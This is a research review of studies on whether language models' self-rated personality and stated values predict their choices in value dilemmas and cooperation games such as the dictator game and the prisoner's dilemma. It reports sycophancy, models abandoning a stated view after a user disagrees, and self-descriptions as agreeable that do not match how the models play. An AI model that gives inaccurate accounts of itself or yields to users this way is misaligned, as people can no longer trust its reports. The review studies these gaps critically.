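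The evidence from Yang and colleagues isn't conclusive. They score each decision partly on the model's explanation, which is itself something the model says. Their two agreeableness tasks had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.21 with people's self-ratings, even after three rounds of revising or replacing tasks that failed to correlate. They also assume that a task that reflects agreeableness in people reflects it in models too.

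Across the 14 models, the correlation between self-rated agreeableness and agreeableness in their choices was −0.10. With so few models, the interval runs from about −0.60 to 0.45, so the study provides little evidence about whether the two measures rank the models similarly. MiniMax M2.5 had a self-rating of 4.58 and the lowest decision score, while DeepSeek V3 had the second-lowest self-rating and the highest decision score.

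The same data suggest that a small gap is a poor sign of self-knowledge, because a model that gives middling answers to everything would also have one. With all five personality traits combined, the smallest model in the study, Alibaba's Qwen3 1.7B, had the smallest gap, less than half that of people, because it scored near the middle of the scale on both measures for most traits.

### What alignment training does to self-reports

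Han and colleagues compared six models before and after alignment training, using questionnaires on self-regulation and the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The trained versions described themselves more flatteringly, and their answers fit together more like a person's. In people, good self-regulation goes with low neuroticism, and only the trained models showed this pattern. Extraversion and conscientiousness didn't clearly change.

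If a coherent self-description reflected a coherent character, the trained models' answers should predict their behavior. The researchers tested this on 12 trained models with tasks adapted from psychology. They measured how many cards a model flips in a gambling game, how strongly it associates social groups with good and bad words, whether its confidence matches its accuracy and stays the same on review, and whether it changes its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagrees. No other player gains or loses from what the model does in these tasks, so the results are only indirect evidence about cooperation.

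About 24 percent of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those were in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. About one association in eight was both significant and in the expected direction. Han and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the version they published at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, that self-reports rarely predict behavior and that when they do, the association is often the opposite of what was expected.

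The test behind this result was strange, so the result is less damning than it sounds. Han and colleagues ran each model 27 times, varying the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), the random seed and the "temperature", which sets how random the output is. In much of the analysis, they checked whether the same model behaved more agreeably under the settings in which it described itself as more agreeable. But the questionnaire and the tasks took place in separate conversations, and there is little reason to expect random variation in one to appear in the other. A model that described itself accurately and identically every time would fail this test, because answers that never vary can't correlate with anything. Since alignment training makes most of the answers more stable, it also makes the test harder to pass.

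The share of associations in the expected direction was 43 to 50 percent for the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 64 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for the largest Qwen model, which has 235 billion parameters. Only the largest Qwen model had a confidence interval entirely above 50 percent. This might mean that self-reports become more accurate as models get larger, but even if none of the 12 models had any real relation between traits and behavior, there would be roughly a one in four chance that at least one would have such an interval.

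Later results don't support the optimistic reading. In the follow-up by Kocielnik and colleagues, most of whom also worked on the first study, the same Qwen model's answers had an average correlation of 0.72 with its behavior when the questions were about the specific behavior and stayed in the conversation during the task. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation dropped to −0.14, the largest fall of any model. Yang and colleagues found that the gap between self-ratings and decisions grew with size among the larger Qwen3 models, and a 235-billion-parameter version had one of the largest gaps in their study.

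### Whether better questions help

Kocielnik and colleagues suspected that the Big Five questionnaire was part of the problem because its traits are so broad. They were right about the questionnaire. Even when it was in the same conversation as the task, only three of 88 correlations between traits and behavior across 11 models were significant, and two of those were in the wrong direction. Questions about the specific behavior did much better, but how much of this survived in separate conversations depended on the task:

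| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to a user's opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking with cards | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still showed a clear positive relation overall in separate conversations.

The models' self-reports on sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion) were fairly consistent between the two setups, with a correlation of 0.59, but their behavior in one setup was almost uncorrelated with their behavior in the other (−0.02). For the large Qwen model, the correlation for behavior was −0.96, so the conditions that made it give in more in one setup made it give in less in the other. This suggests that the high correlations within one conversation are partly an effect of asking the question.

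The results for honesty are more encouraging, because most of the correlation remained when the model could not see the questionnaire. No study here shows whether cooperation is more like honesty or sycophancy. Sycophancy seems closer, because a player's best response in a game also depends heavily on what someone else has just done.

### Personas change the answers more than the behavior

Han and colleagues instructed models to adopt an agreeable persona and checked whether their self-ratings and sycophancy changed. They then used each score to predict whether the persona was present. The coefficient for self-rated agreeableness was about 3.95, so an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 50. The coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03, which left the odds almost unchanged. Results varied somewhat between three ways of wording the persona,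 but the effect on behavior was always small. A persona with strong self-regulation also had no reliable effect on risk-taking.

Sycophancy is a questionable test of agreeableness, though, because a kind and cooperative person doesn't have to abandon a moral view when somebody disagrees with it. Yang and colleagues at least used tasks chosen for their relation to the trait in people, and their results are less stark. They assigned personas that should score 4 or 2 on a trait and measured how far each model was from the target. For 12 of the 14 models, the decisions were further from the target than the self-ratings were. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was off by 0.54 points in its decisions and 0.31 in its self-ratings.

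A model that ignored its persona would miss the two targets by at least 1 point on average, because the targets are 2 points apart. All 14 models did better than this, and most missed by 0.4 to 0.7 points. The personas therefore affected the models' decisions, but less than they affected their self-descriptions.

### Personality scores and the prisoner's dilemma

Studies that combine a questionnaire with an actual game are harder to find. Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, gave three OpenAI models the Big Five questionnaire 20 times each and then had them play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against simple programmed opponents. The self-ratings for agreeableness were practically identical:

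| | Agreeableness (1 to 5) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.24 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 4.27 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 | 4.27 | 0.18 |
| People | 3.66 | 0.72 |

For each model, the standard deviation measures variation between repeated runs, while for people it measures differences between individuals. The three models' scores differ by 0.03 points, much less than each model's score varies between runs. This is an extreme case of restricted range, so the questionnaire can't rank these models.

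The models differed more in their moves than in their questionnaire scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo cooperated relatively often even with opponents that always defected or chose at random. GPT-4o was more cautious, and GPT-5 cooperated much less than GPT-4o with the random opponent. GPT-5 also cooperated less with friendly opponents, largely because it often defected in the last round, when nobody could retaliate.

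GPT-5's refusal to cooperate with an opponent that always defects is compatible with being agreeable, and most people would call it sensible. Its last-round defections against friendly opponents are better evidence that it is less agreeable than its self-ratings suggest, because it took advantage of a partner that had cooperated throughout. The study covers only three models, all from one company, so it can show that models with equal self-ratings sometimes play differently, but not how often this happens.

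Sakai and colleagues repeated the games after telling each model its own questionnaire scores. Cooperation stayed the same or rose, and GPT-5's cooperation with the friendly opponents approached 100 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o also cooperated more with the opponents that exploited them, which lowered their payoffs.

Models' statements and moves agree better in studies where researchers set the trait themselves, but only because the researchers gave the model the statement before it moved. A high agreeableness score in a prompt probably works much like an instruction to be agreeable. These studies often find a strong effect on play. In *Interpolative Decoding* (2025), the strength of a prompted honesty-humility trait correlated with payouts in the dictator game at 0.74 or higher, and *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation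 Engineering* (2025) changed how models treat other players by adjusting agreeableness inside the network. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) likewise gives models a set of values before measuring their questionnaire answers and their choices in a charity donation game. These experiments can show that developers are able to make a model more cooperative, but they can't show whether an unprompted model's description of itself as agreeable predicts its moves.

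## Stated principles compared with choices in scenarios

A principle is easier to check against behavior than a personality score, because it implies an answer in particular cases. If a model agrees that pay should depend on contribution, that implies a larger share of a bonus for whoever contributed more, while an agreeableness score of 4.2 doesn't imply any specific division. Several studies therefore ask a model for a general principle and then for a decision in a concrete case. They usually call the answers "stated" and "revealed" preferences, terms from economics for what people say they prefer and what their choices imply.

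### Principles and the cases that test them

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 questions about principles of morality, risk, fairness, reciprocity and a few other subjects, each with two possible answers. They asked the model each question in 11 wordings. If the model's answer favors a principle in 10 of the 11, they estimate the probability that it favors that principle as 10/11.

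They then gave the model 124 short cases, about five per question, again with two possible answers. The variants of a case differ in a single factor. In one pair, somebody who contributed 5 percent less than the others demands an equal bonus, and the model has to pick whether the reason is that performance is hard to measure or that the person wants more money. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked the money when the person was a colleague, but the difficulty of measuring performance when the person was "you".

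The main measure is the absolute deviation, the difference between how often the model favors a principle in general and how often it follows that principle in the cases. A model that favors a principle in 9 of 11 wordings and follows it in 5 of 10 cases has a deviation of 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

These averages probably overstate the inconsistency. A deviation can't be negative, so random variation pushes the average up. With 11 wordings and five cases, even a model with the same 80 percent chance of favoring the principle every time would have an average deviation of about 0.17.

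Some of the contradictions are also questionable. GPT-4.1 answered yes when asked whether people prioritize looks over money in a partner. It then chose the more attractive partner when playing a man called Peter and the richer one when playing a woman called Kate. This looks like a gender stereotype, but it doesn't contradict a principle, because the first answer was a belief about other people.

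Gu and colleagues also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and conclude from it that context changes GPT-4.1's principles more deeply than Gemini's. This conclusion is shaky because some of the published values can't be right. On one risk question, Gemini has a deviation of 0.312 but a divergence of zero, which is only possible if the two distributions are identical. The cause may be neutral replies, which Gu and colleagues count for neither principle, so the probabilities may not add up to 1.

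Gu and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to about 84 percent of the general questions in most categories, even though the prompts asked for one of two options. It did make decisions in the concrete cases. The results therefore cover only models that stated a principle when asked.

### Many matches and a low score

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) test models with ValueActionLens, which combines 56 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory with 12 countries and 11 topics, for example loyalty in the context of religion in the United States. The model rates each value on a four-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with no neutral midpoint. Separately, it picks one of two descriptions of behavior, one written to express the value and the other to reject it, again with no neutral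 option. Shen and colleagues average the answers over eight wordings and reduce the result to "agree" or "disagree".

They conclude that models' values and actions align poorly, based on F1 scores that run from about 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 would be perfect. But the same paper reports that statement and choice differed in only 14 to 19 percent of the 7,392 comparisons for each model. Both figures can be correct, because this F1 score leaves out every case in which the model endorses a value and picks the matching behavior:

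F1 = 2 × both reject / (2 × both reject + mismatches)

Suppose that in 100 comparisons a model endorses the value and acts on it 75 times, rejects it in both statement and action 10 times, and contradicts itself 15 times. Its answers match 85 percent of the time, but its F1 score, which leaves out the 75 matching endorsements, is 20/35, or 0.57, about the same as GPT-4o mini's. If the researchers had reversed the coding, the score would have left out the 10 matching rejections instead and been 150/165, or 0.91. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance lowers the scores and estimate that random answers would get about 0.3.

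A mismatch could mean that a model overstates how much it acts on a value only if the model endorsed the value and then chose against it. Claude Sonnet 4 did this in 903 of its 1,106 mismatches. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly did the reverse, rejecting a value and then choosing the behavior that expressed it in 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches.

Even then, the mismatch may come from the two options offered. In one example, a model endorses loyalty, then chooses to criticize members of its religious group when it disagrees with them rather than give "unwavering support for them in every instance". Many loyal people would make the same choice. Because there is no option for moderate loyalty, a model that values loyalty within limits appears to contradict itself.

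### Whether reasoning closes the gap

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tests whether models act on their values more often when they think about them first. Its framework, VALDI, uses 4,941 dilemmas written as requests for advice. For each dilemma, the model states whether good advice would encourage, discourage or be neutral about each of ten broad values, such as security or achievement. It then writes the advice, either immediately or after four steps of written reasoning. A second model judges which values the advice promotes.

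The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the three possible answers, for the same 500 dilemmas. Random answers would score about 0.30.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Reasoning didn't close the gap between stated values and advice for any model, and it widened the gap slightly for three of the four. Across the full set of dilemmas, GPT-4o's advice was an average total of 3.4 steps per dilemma away from its stated values without reasoning and 3.6 with it, where one step is the distance from "encourage" to "neutral".

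Part of the gap probably arises because Rakshit and colleagues count any value the advice doesn't mention as neutral. If a model's stated aim is to encourage five values but its short answer covers only two, the other three count as mismatches, even though the answer doesn't go against any of the five. They also instruct the judging model to leave a value out when in doubt.

Their attempts to repair the advice fit this explanation. Rewriting GPT-4o's final advice to match its stated values raised its score from 0.45 to as much as 0.58, while revising its reasoning hardly helped. The same judging system guided the rewriting and scored the result, which favors the rewritten versions. However, human raters also preferred the rewritten versions about two thirds of the time when they had a preference.

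### How neutral answers change the result

A small invented example shows how much the treatment of neutral answers can matter. A researcher asks a model ten questions about whether people should share, pairs each with a concrete case, and allows "it depends" both times:

| Number of pairs | Principle | Case |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | share | share |
| 1 | share | keep |
| 2 | share | it depends |
| 3 | it depends | it depends |

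If the researcher drops every pair that contains a neutral answer, the two answers agree in 4 of the 5 remaining pairs (80 percent). If two "it depends" answers also count as agreement, and no pairs are dropped, the rate is 7 of 10 (70 percent). If both answers must commit to the same side to count, it is 4 of 10 (40 percent).

Removing the neutral option doesn't solve the problem, because agreement then depends on the model's default answer when it has no clear view. If it defaults to "share" at both stages, agreement rises to 90 percent, even though the model took a side in only half of the cases when it could stay neutral. If it defaults to "share" for principles and "keep" for cases, agreement is 40 percent, and most of the disagreement comes from questions on which the model would have chosen the neutral option.

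*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of effect in 24 real models. Its method, from *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ranks 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in two ways. For the stated ranking, the model repeatedly chooses between two values with no context. The other ranking comes from the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but exposing the manipulation would halt trials that are helping terminal patients. Each action is labelled with the values that support it, and choosing an action counts as a win for its values over those supporting the alternative. The wins and losses produce a rating for each value, as in chess.

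The Spearman correlation measures how similar the two rankings are. It compares values within a single model, so it is closer to tracking than to rank agreement between models.

With forced choices at both stages, Chiu and colleagues found correlations between stated priorities and choices of −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and first in their choices. With only 16 values, a correlation has to be about 0.5 or more in either direction to be statistically significant, so these results show no detectable relation. They don't show that the models do the opposite of what they claim. Privacy may also have ranked first in the choices partly because of other values on the same side of a dilemma. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, criticize a similar method for assuming that all the values behind an action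 matter equally.

Mahajan and colleagues added two neutral answers, "equal" and "it depends", and left them out when calculating the rankings:

| Questions about values | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely between models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Considerably higher |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

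For Llama 3.1 405B, allowing neutral answers to the questions about values raised the correlation from about 0.2 to about 0.7. The models chose neutral answers 48 to 100 percent of the time. Mahajan and colleagues argue that dropping the neutral answers removes comparisons on which the model has only a weak preference or none. Forcing a choice between two values that a model ranks equally adds noise to its stated ranking, and this noise looks like a gap between the model's stated values and its choices.

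This explanation is plausible, but the neutral options may not have been the only change. The forced-choice baseline reproduces Chiu and colleagues' protocol, which includes questions about which value is more important to the model. The new questions are about which of two conflicting values should take priority, and this is much closer to the choice in a dilemma. If the baseline kept the old wording, some of the improvement could come from better questions.

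The collapse in the last row results mostly from discarding data. Some models were neutral in nearly all the dilemmas, much like the models in Andric's pilot that always took the balanced option. Mahajan and colleagues exclude models only if they were neutral more than 99 percent of the time, so a model that was neutral in 98 percent of the 3,000 dilemmas would have its 16 values ranked from 60 decisions. Those decisions are also unlikely to be typical, since a model tends to choose a side when the dilemma is easy for it. Mahajan and colleagues agree that the correlation is an unreliable summary in this condition.

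A model that gives a neutral answer such as "it depends" may still have a preference, and a researcher can't tell from the reply alone. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested social bias with questions like whether a school should hire Mary or James, with no information about either. Models chose between the two less often when they had a neutral option, but the choices they did make were still heavily skewed. Even when models claimed to be choosing at random, they didn't choose evenly.

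The format of an answer can also produce a gap. Nair and Wang inferred models' values from short decisions and from the order of the arguments in long answers, and the two sets of values matched only weakly. Values inferred from long answers with five arguments also matched poorly with those from answers with ten or twenty. Since all of these are written answers, the mismatches are not gaps between words and actions.

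Mahajan and colleagues also tried to make the models' choices match their stated principles by giving each model its own ranking as a strict order of priority before it decided the dilemmas. This rarely helped, and the Claude models did worse. But the rankings left out answers of "equal" or "it depends," which together made up about half or more of some models' answers. Those models now had to apply a strict order without exceptions, so it isn't clear that they were disregarding their own principles when they failed to follow it.

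### What carries over to cooperation

None of these studies has a second player who makes a move. Some of Gu and colleagues' risk cases have payoffs, such as $50 for sure or a 50 percent chance of $100, but these don't depend on anybody else's choice. A model deciding whether to report manipulated results doesn't have to guess what anybody else will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, a model can sincerely endorse cooperation and still defect because it expects the other player to defect. The size of the gap in these studies is therefore a poor guide to its size in games. Gu and colleagues' questions about reciprocity come closest to cooperation, and GPT-4.1's answers were least consistent on these, with an average deviation of 0.617. But there were only four such questions, and Gemini's average on them was 0.288, below its overall average.

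The problem with neutral answers carries over only to the statements, because the prisoner's dilemma has no neutral move. This suggests allowing neutral answers in the questionnaire and comparing only the non-neutral ones with the forced moves in the game. Mahajan and colleagues found the most agreement under this arrangement.

Dropping the neutral answers would be a mistake here, though. If a researcher asks a model whether it would cooperate with a stranger, "it depends on what they do" is an accurate answer if the model copies the other player's last move. It would be better to ask what the decision depends on and check whether the model's moves depend on the same thing.

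## How language models share resources in games

Language models' generosity depends a lot on the game. Most models are fairly generous when they simply divide a pot, but many stop helping when the other players also have moves to make.

### Dividing a pot of money

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave a version of the dictator game to ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model chose what share of a pot to offer another player. If the other player turned the offer down, the model kept the whole pot, so a purely self-interested player would offer nothing. Most models offered close to half, and the size of the pot hardly affected the share.

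The model's role often mattered more. In one version of the prompt, the model advised "Player A", who was dividing the pot. In another, it played Player A itself. In a third, the prompt addressed the model directly and described a pot to be divided "between us". The average offers below follow from the paper's regression estimates, for a small pot and a prompt that didn't ask for reasons:

| Model | Advising Player A | Playing Player A | Dividing "between us" |
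|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama 4 Scout advised Player A to keep nearly everything, but gave away nearly half when it was Player A. Andric's altruism scenarios, which asked models to advise a friend, could therefore be a poor guide to what models do with their own points. We would also expect a helpful assistant to recommend an offer of zero, because the person it is advising does best by keeping the pot.

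In the "between us" version, where the user is the recipient, models might give partly to please the user. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral Small 3.1 offered the user much less than it offered an unnamed Player B.

Some models explained their offers with reasoning that suits the ultimatum game, where a rejected offer leaves both players with nothing. Phi 4 justified offering 40 percent by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 percent. Gemma 3 justified offering almost nothing by predicting that the recipient would accept it anyway. But in Cook and colleagues' game, a model loses nothing if its offer is rejected, so it doesn't need to make an acceptable one. Some of the even splits may therefore have been attempts to avoid rejection rather than acts of generosity. The paper quotes only a few of these explanations, so it's hard to say how many were.

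### Generous in one game, selfish in another

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues tested six models, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two, on four one-shot dilemmas. These were the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and a traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and whoever names the lower price gains at the other's expense. The prompts told the models to maximize their own points. The recent models consistently defected, in most cases 100 percent of the time. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, although it contributed in only about 20 percent of the public goods games.

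These models and their instructions differed from Cook and colleagues', so the contrast doesn't show that any one model is both generous and selfish. Li and Shirado found a clearer case in DeepSeek-V3, which gave away an average of 49 percent in the dictator game but cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas and 23 of 100 public goods games.

This pattern can't come from how much the model values other players' points in general. For each point a player gives up, the others gain three times as much in Li and Shirado's public goods game as in their dictator game, so a player who gives in the dictator game out of kindness should be even more willing to contribute to the pot.

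A dislike of inequality could explain it. Cook and colleagues use a standard formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which a player values an outcome as

value = own points − a × (how far ahead the player is) − b × (how far behind the player is)

In the dictator game, each point the player gives away lowers its score by one and its lead by two. The player therefore gives half if *a*, its dislike of being ahead, is above 0.5, and keeps everything if *a* is below 0.5. Cook and colleagues estimate *a* at about 1.5 for Phi 4 and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. The average they cite for people is below 0.5, so most of the models they tested seem to dislike being ahead more than people do.

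In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets 0. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5 − 5a, so a player with *a* above 0.4 will cooperate. If the other player defects, defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth −5b, so the player will defect however much it dislikes inequality. With the estimates for Phi 4, where *b* is about 1.8, cooperating is better only if the other player is at least 65 percent likely to cooperate. A player with these preferences would split the pot evenly in the dictator game but still defect against a stranger it didn't trust to cooperate.

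Li and Shirado didn't measure what DeepSeek-V3 predicted the other players would do, so this is only one possible explanation. A simpler one may be that the model chooses a middle option when there is one. An even split is the middle option in the dictator game, while the prisoner's dilemma has none. In Andric's pilot, models chose a compromise every time they were offered one.

### Does reasoning make models selfish?

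Li and Shirado's main comparison was between ordinary models and "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The title of their paper, *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed*, refers to a disputed finding that people who decide quickly cooperate more. Each figure below comes from 100 trials:

| Without → with reasoning | Share given in dictator game | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in public goods game |
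|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

In all four pairs, the reasoning model was less generous in the dictator game. In the other two games, the OpenAI and Google models went from nearly always cooperating to nearly always defecting, while Claude hardly changed.

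The Claude pair is the cleanest comparison of the four because it is one model with reasoning turned on or off. The other pairs are separately released models, which may differ in more than reasoning. But Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o work through the public goods game in steps, and its cooperation fell from 96 percent to 33 percent with 15 steps, so reasoning can have a large effect within a single model. The content of the steps may have mattered as much as their number, because GPT-4o also wrote the list of steps, and in one example the last of five was partly to "ensure self-interest".

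Li and Shirado also used three games about punishment. In the ultimatum game, the model could turn down a low offer at its own expense. In the second game, it could pay to punish a player who had failed to cooperate with it, and in the third, a player who had failed to cooperate with somebody else. OpenAI's o1 punished on behalf of somebody else in 59 percent of trials, compared with 98 percent for GPT-4o. o1 was therefore less willing than GPT-4o to pay for the sake of cooperation, whether by giving or by punishing. The results for DeepSeek and Claude were mixed, and their reasoning versions punished more in some games.

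These differences between models also affect how much groups earn. Li and Shirado had groups of four models play ten rounds of a public goods game. In a mixed group, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. But groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 players earned 740.

CoopEval both supports and qualifies these results. Tewolde and colleagues also prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, and its low rate of contribution was close to its rate in Li and Shirado's stepwise version. But Gemini 3 Flash defected even with its reasoning turned off and instructions to give only its decision, so written reasoning is not necessary for defection, at least in newer models. Because Gemini 3 Flash's cooperation was already close to zero without reasoning, comparing it with and without reasoning can't show whether reasoning makes it more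 selfish.

Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even their ordinary models on text from reasoning models. If so, a model could have learned the conclusion that reasoning tends to lead to, without reasoning when it plays. They don't test this.

Affonso compares two more models with and without their thinking modes, and the mode made little difference in either. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39 to 40 percent of rounds with or without it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 26.5 percent with it and 28.5 percent without it. However, the models also wrote out reasons before their moves when the mode was off, so these comparisons are between more and less reasoning. The models also played mostly repeated games, where careful reasoning can favor cooperation.

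### Developers and generations

Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games and found that they behaved much more alike in the competitive and coordination games than in the cooperative ones. The company that made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, its generation or whether it was a reasoning model. The four larger Claude models all cooperated between 69 and 72 percent of the time. Cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3, while OpenAI's small models nearly stopped cooperating over roughly the same period. But the larger GPT-5.4, also one of OpenAI's newer models, cooperated 48.4 percent of the time.

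These rates depend partly on how often the opponents cooperated. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after its opponent had defected. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1 percent of the time even after its opponent had cooperated, so its opponents' defections don't explain its low average.

The nine largest models played only against fixed programmed strategies, with one trial per combination, while the 16 smaller ones also played each other. Part of the gap between the larger Claude models and the two Haiku models (39 to 40 percent) could therefore come from the difference in opponents. The trends for Google's Flash models and OpenAI's small models are more reliable because these models all faced the same opponents.

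The last round is the best place to look for cooperation that goes against a player's own interest. People usually cooperate in 10 to 20 percent of last rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 percent, and the newest Gemini models cooperated in none. The Gemini result matches CoopEval, where Gemini 3 Flash defected in one-shot games.

The two studies' results match less closely for Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 defected in CoopEval, while Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 56 to 59 percent of the last rounds in Affonso's study. This may be because the models in Affonso's study had nine rounds of history with the same partner, or because Tewolde and colleagues told the models in CoopEval to maximize their points.

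### The same models before and after training

None of these comparisons shows what alignment training does, because all of the models had already been through it. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, compared three stages of seven small open models. The first was the "base" model, trained only to predict text. The second had also learned from demonstrations of good answers, and the third from preferences or rewards as well. Copies of each model played each other for 200 rounds. These are average cooperation rates when the models could see up to 40 past rounds:

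| Game | Base | After demonstrations | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma with donations | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Public goods game | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance game | 87% | 76% | 78% |

Training reduced cooperation most in games where helping is costly. In the volunteer's dilemma, one player has to pay for something that benefits everybody. The assurance game depends more on trust than on sacrifice, because contributing pays off as long as enough others contribute. But training made the models more cooperative in the traveler's dilemma, where the trained versions named higher prices than the base models, which is better for both players.

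These results don't show that base models are kind and that training makes them selfish. In the donation game, the base models cooperated at almost the same rate whether the others received 2.4 times what the donor gave up or only 1.1 times. A 54 percent rate that barely changes with the payoffs could be close to random choice. Base models are also worse at following instructions, and all the models were prompted to aim for a high long-run score. But the prompts also gave a 99 percent chance of another round, so even a selfish player had good reason to keep cooperation going. In the donation and public goods games, the trained models earned fewer points on average than the base models.

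Most of the drop had happened by the end of training on demonstrations, before the stage that rewards the answers people prefer. This later stage raised cooperation by about 9 percentage points in one-shot public goods games, but the increase disappeared when the models played repeatedly. None of the seven games was a dictator game, so the results don't show whether training makes models more generous when they simply divide a pot.

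The names of the moves also strongly affect how often models cooperate. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four trained models play 50-round prisoner's dilemmas. The three larger models cooperated every time when the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect" and the prompt asked only for a move, but only 36 to 52 percent of the time when the moves were called "Circle" and "Square", with the same payoffs. In six randomly generated dilemmas with neutral names, they cooperated between 0 and 39 percent of the time. Step-by-step reasoning also removed most of their cooperation when the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect".

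Lekeas and Stamatopoulos traced this in the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, to a shift toward "Cooperate" late in the network's internal processing. They report that the shift already exists in the base model and that later training only modifies it. They also claim, more broadly, that the final size of this shift matches how three models behave when they reason. This is doubtful because it treats the largest Llama model as fully cooperative when it reasons, while their own results show it defecting almost every time.

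*M-CARE* (2026) also argues that cooperation doesn't come only from training on human feedback, because small models such as Mistral 7B cooperated in every match. But it doesn't compare models before and after that training, and it acknowledges that such a comparison is needed.

### Kind words or problems to solve

Andric attributed the gap between models' questionnaire answers and their choices in games to training that rewards kind words more than acts that require giving something up. Another possible explanation is that models treat a game as a problem with a correct answer, and the textbook answer to a prisoner's dilemma is to defect.

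What models write while they play gives the first explanation only limited support. Tewolde and colleagues had a second model look for 15 kinds of justification in the players' reasoning. In the one-shot games, only a few responses, all from Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, appealed to trust or other people's welfare. In Affonso's data, Claude models mentioned fairness and mutual benefit two to three times as often as other companies' models did, and they also cooperated the most. Gemini 3 models wrote about trust and reputation through round 9, then switched to strategic terms in round 10, when they defected. The models' words and moves in a game mostly agree, so the mismatch is between how they describe themselves in a questionnaire and how they talk and act in a game.

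This fits the idea that how a task is presented determines how a model approaches it, so that a model states its values in a questionnaire about altruism but treats a list of payoffs as an exercise. Cook and colleagues found that models also became more self-interested when the same division of money was presented as a currency exchange. If models treat some tasks as problems to solve, we would expect reasoning to reduce cooperation in one-shot games, as it usually does in models that cooperate to begin with. We would also expect trained models to respond more to the payoffs than base models do. This happened in Liu and colleagues' public goods game, where trained models' cooperation fell by about 10 percentage points as contributing became more expensive, compared with 3 points for the base models.

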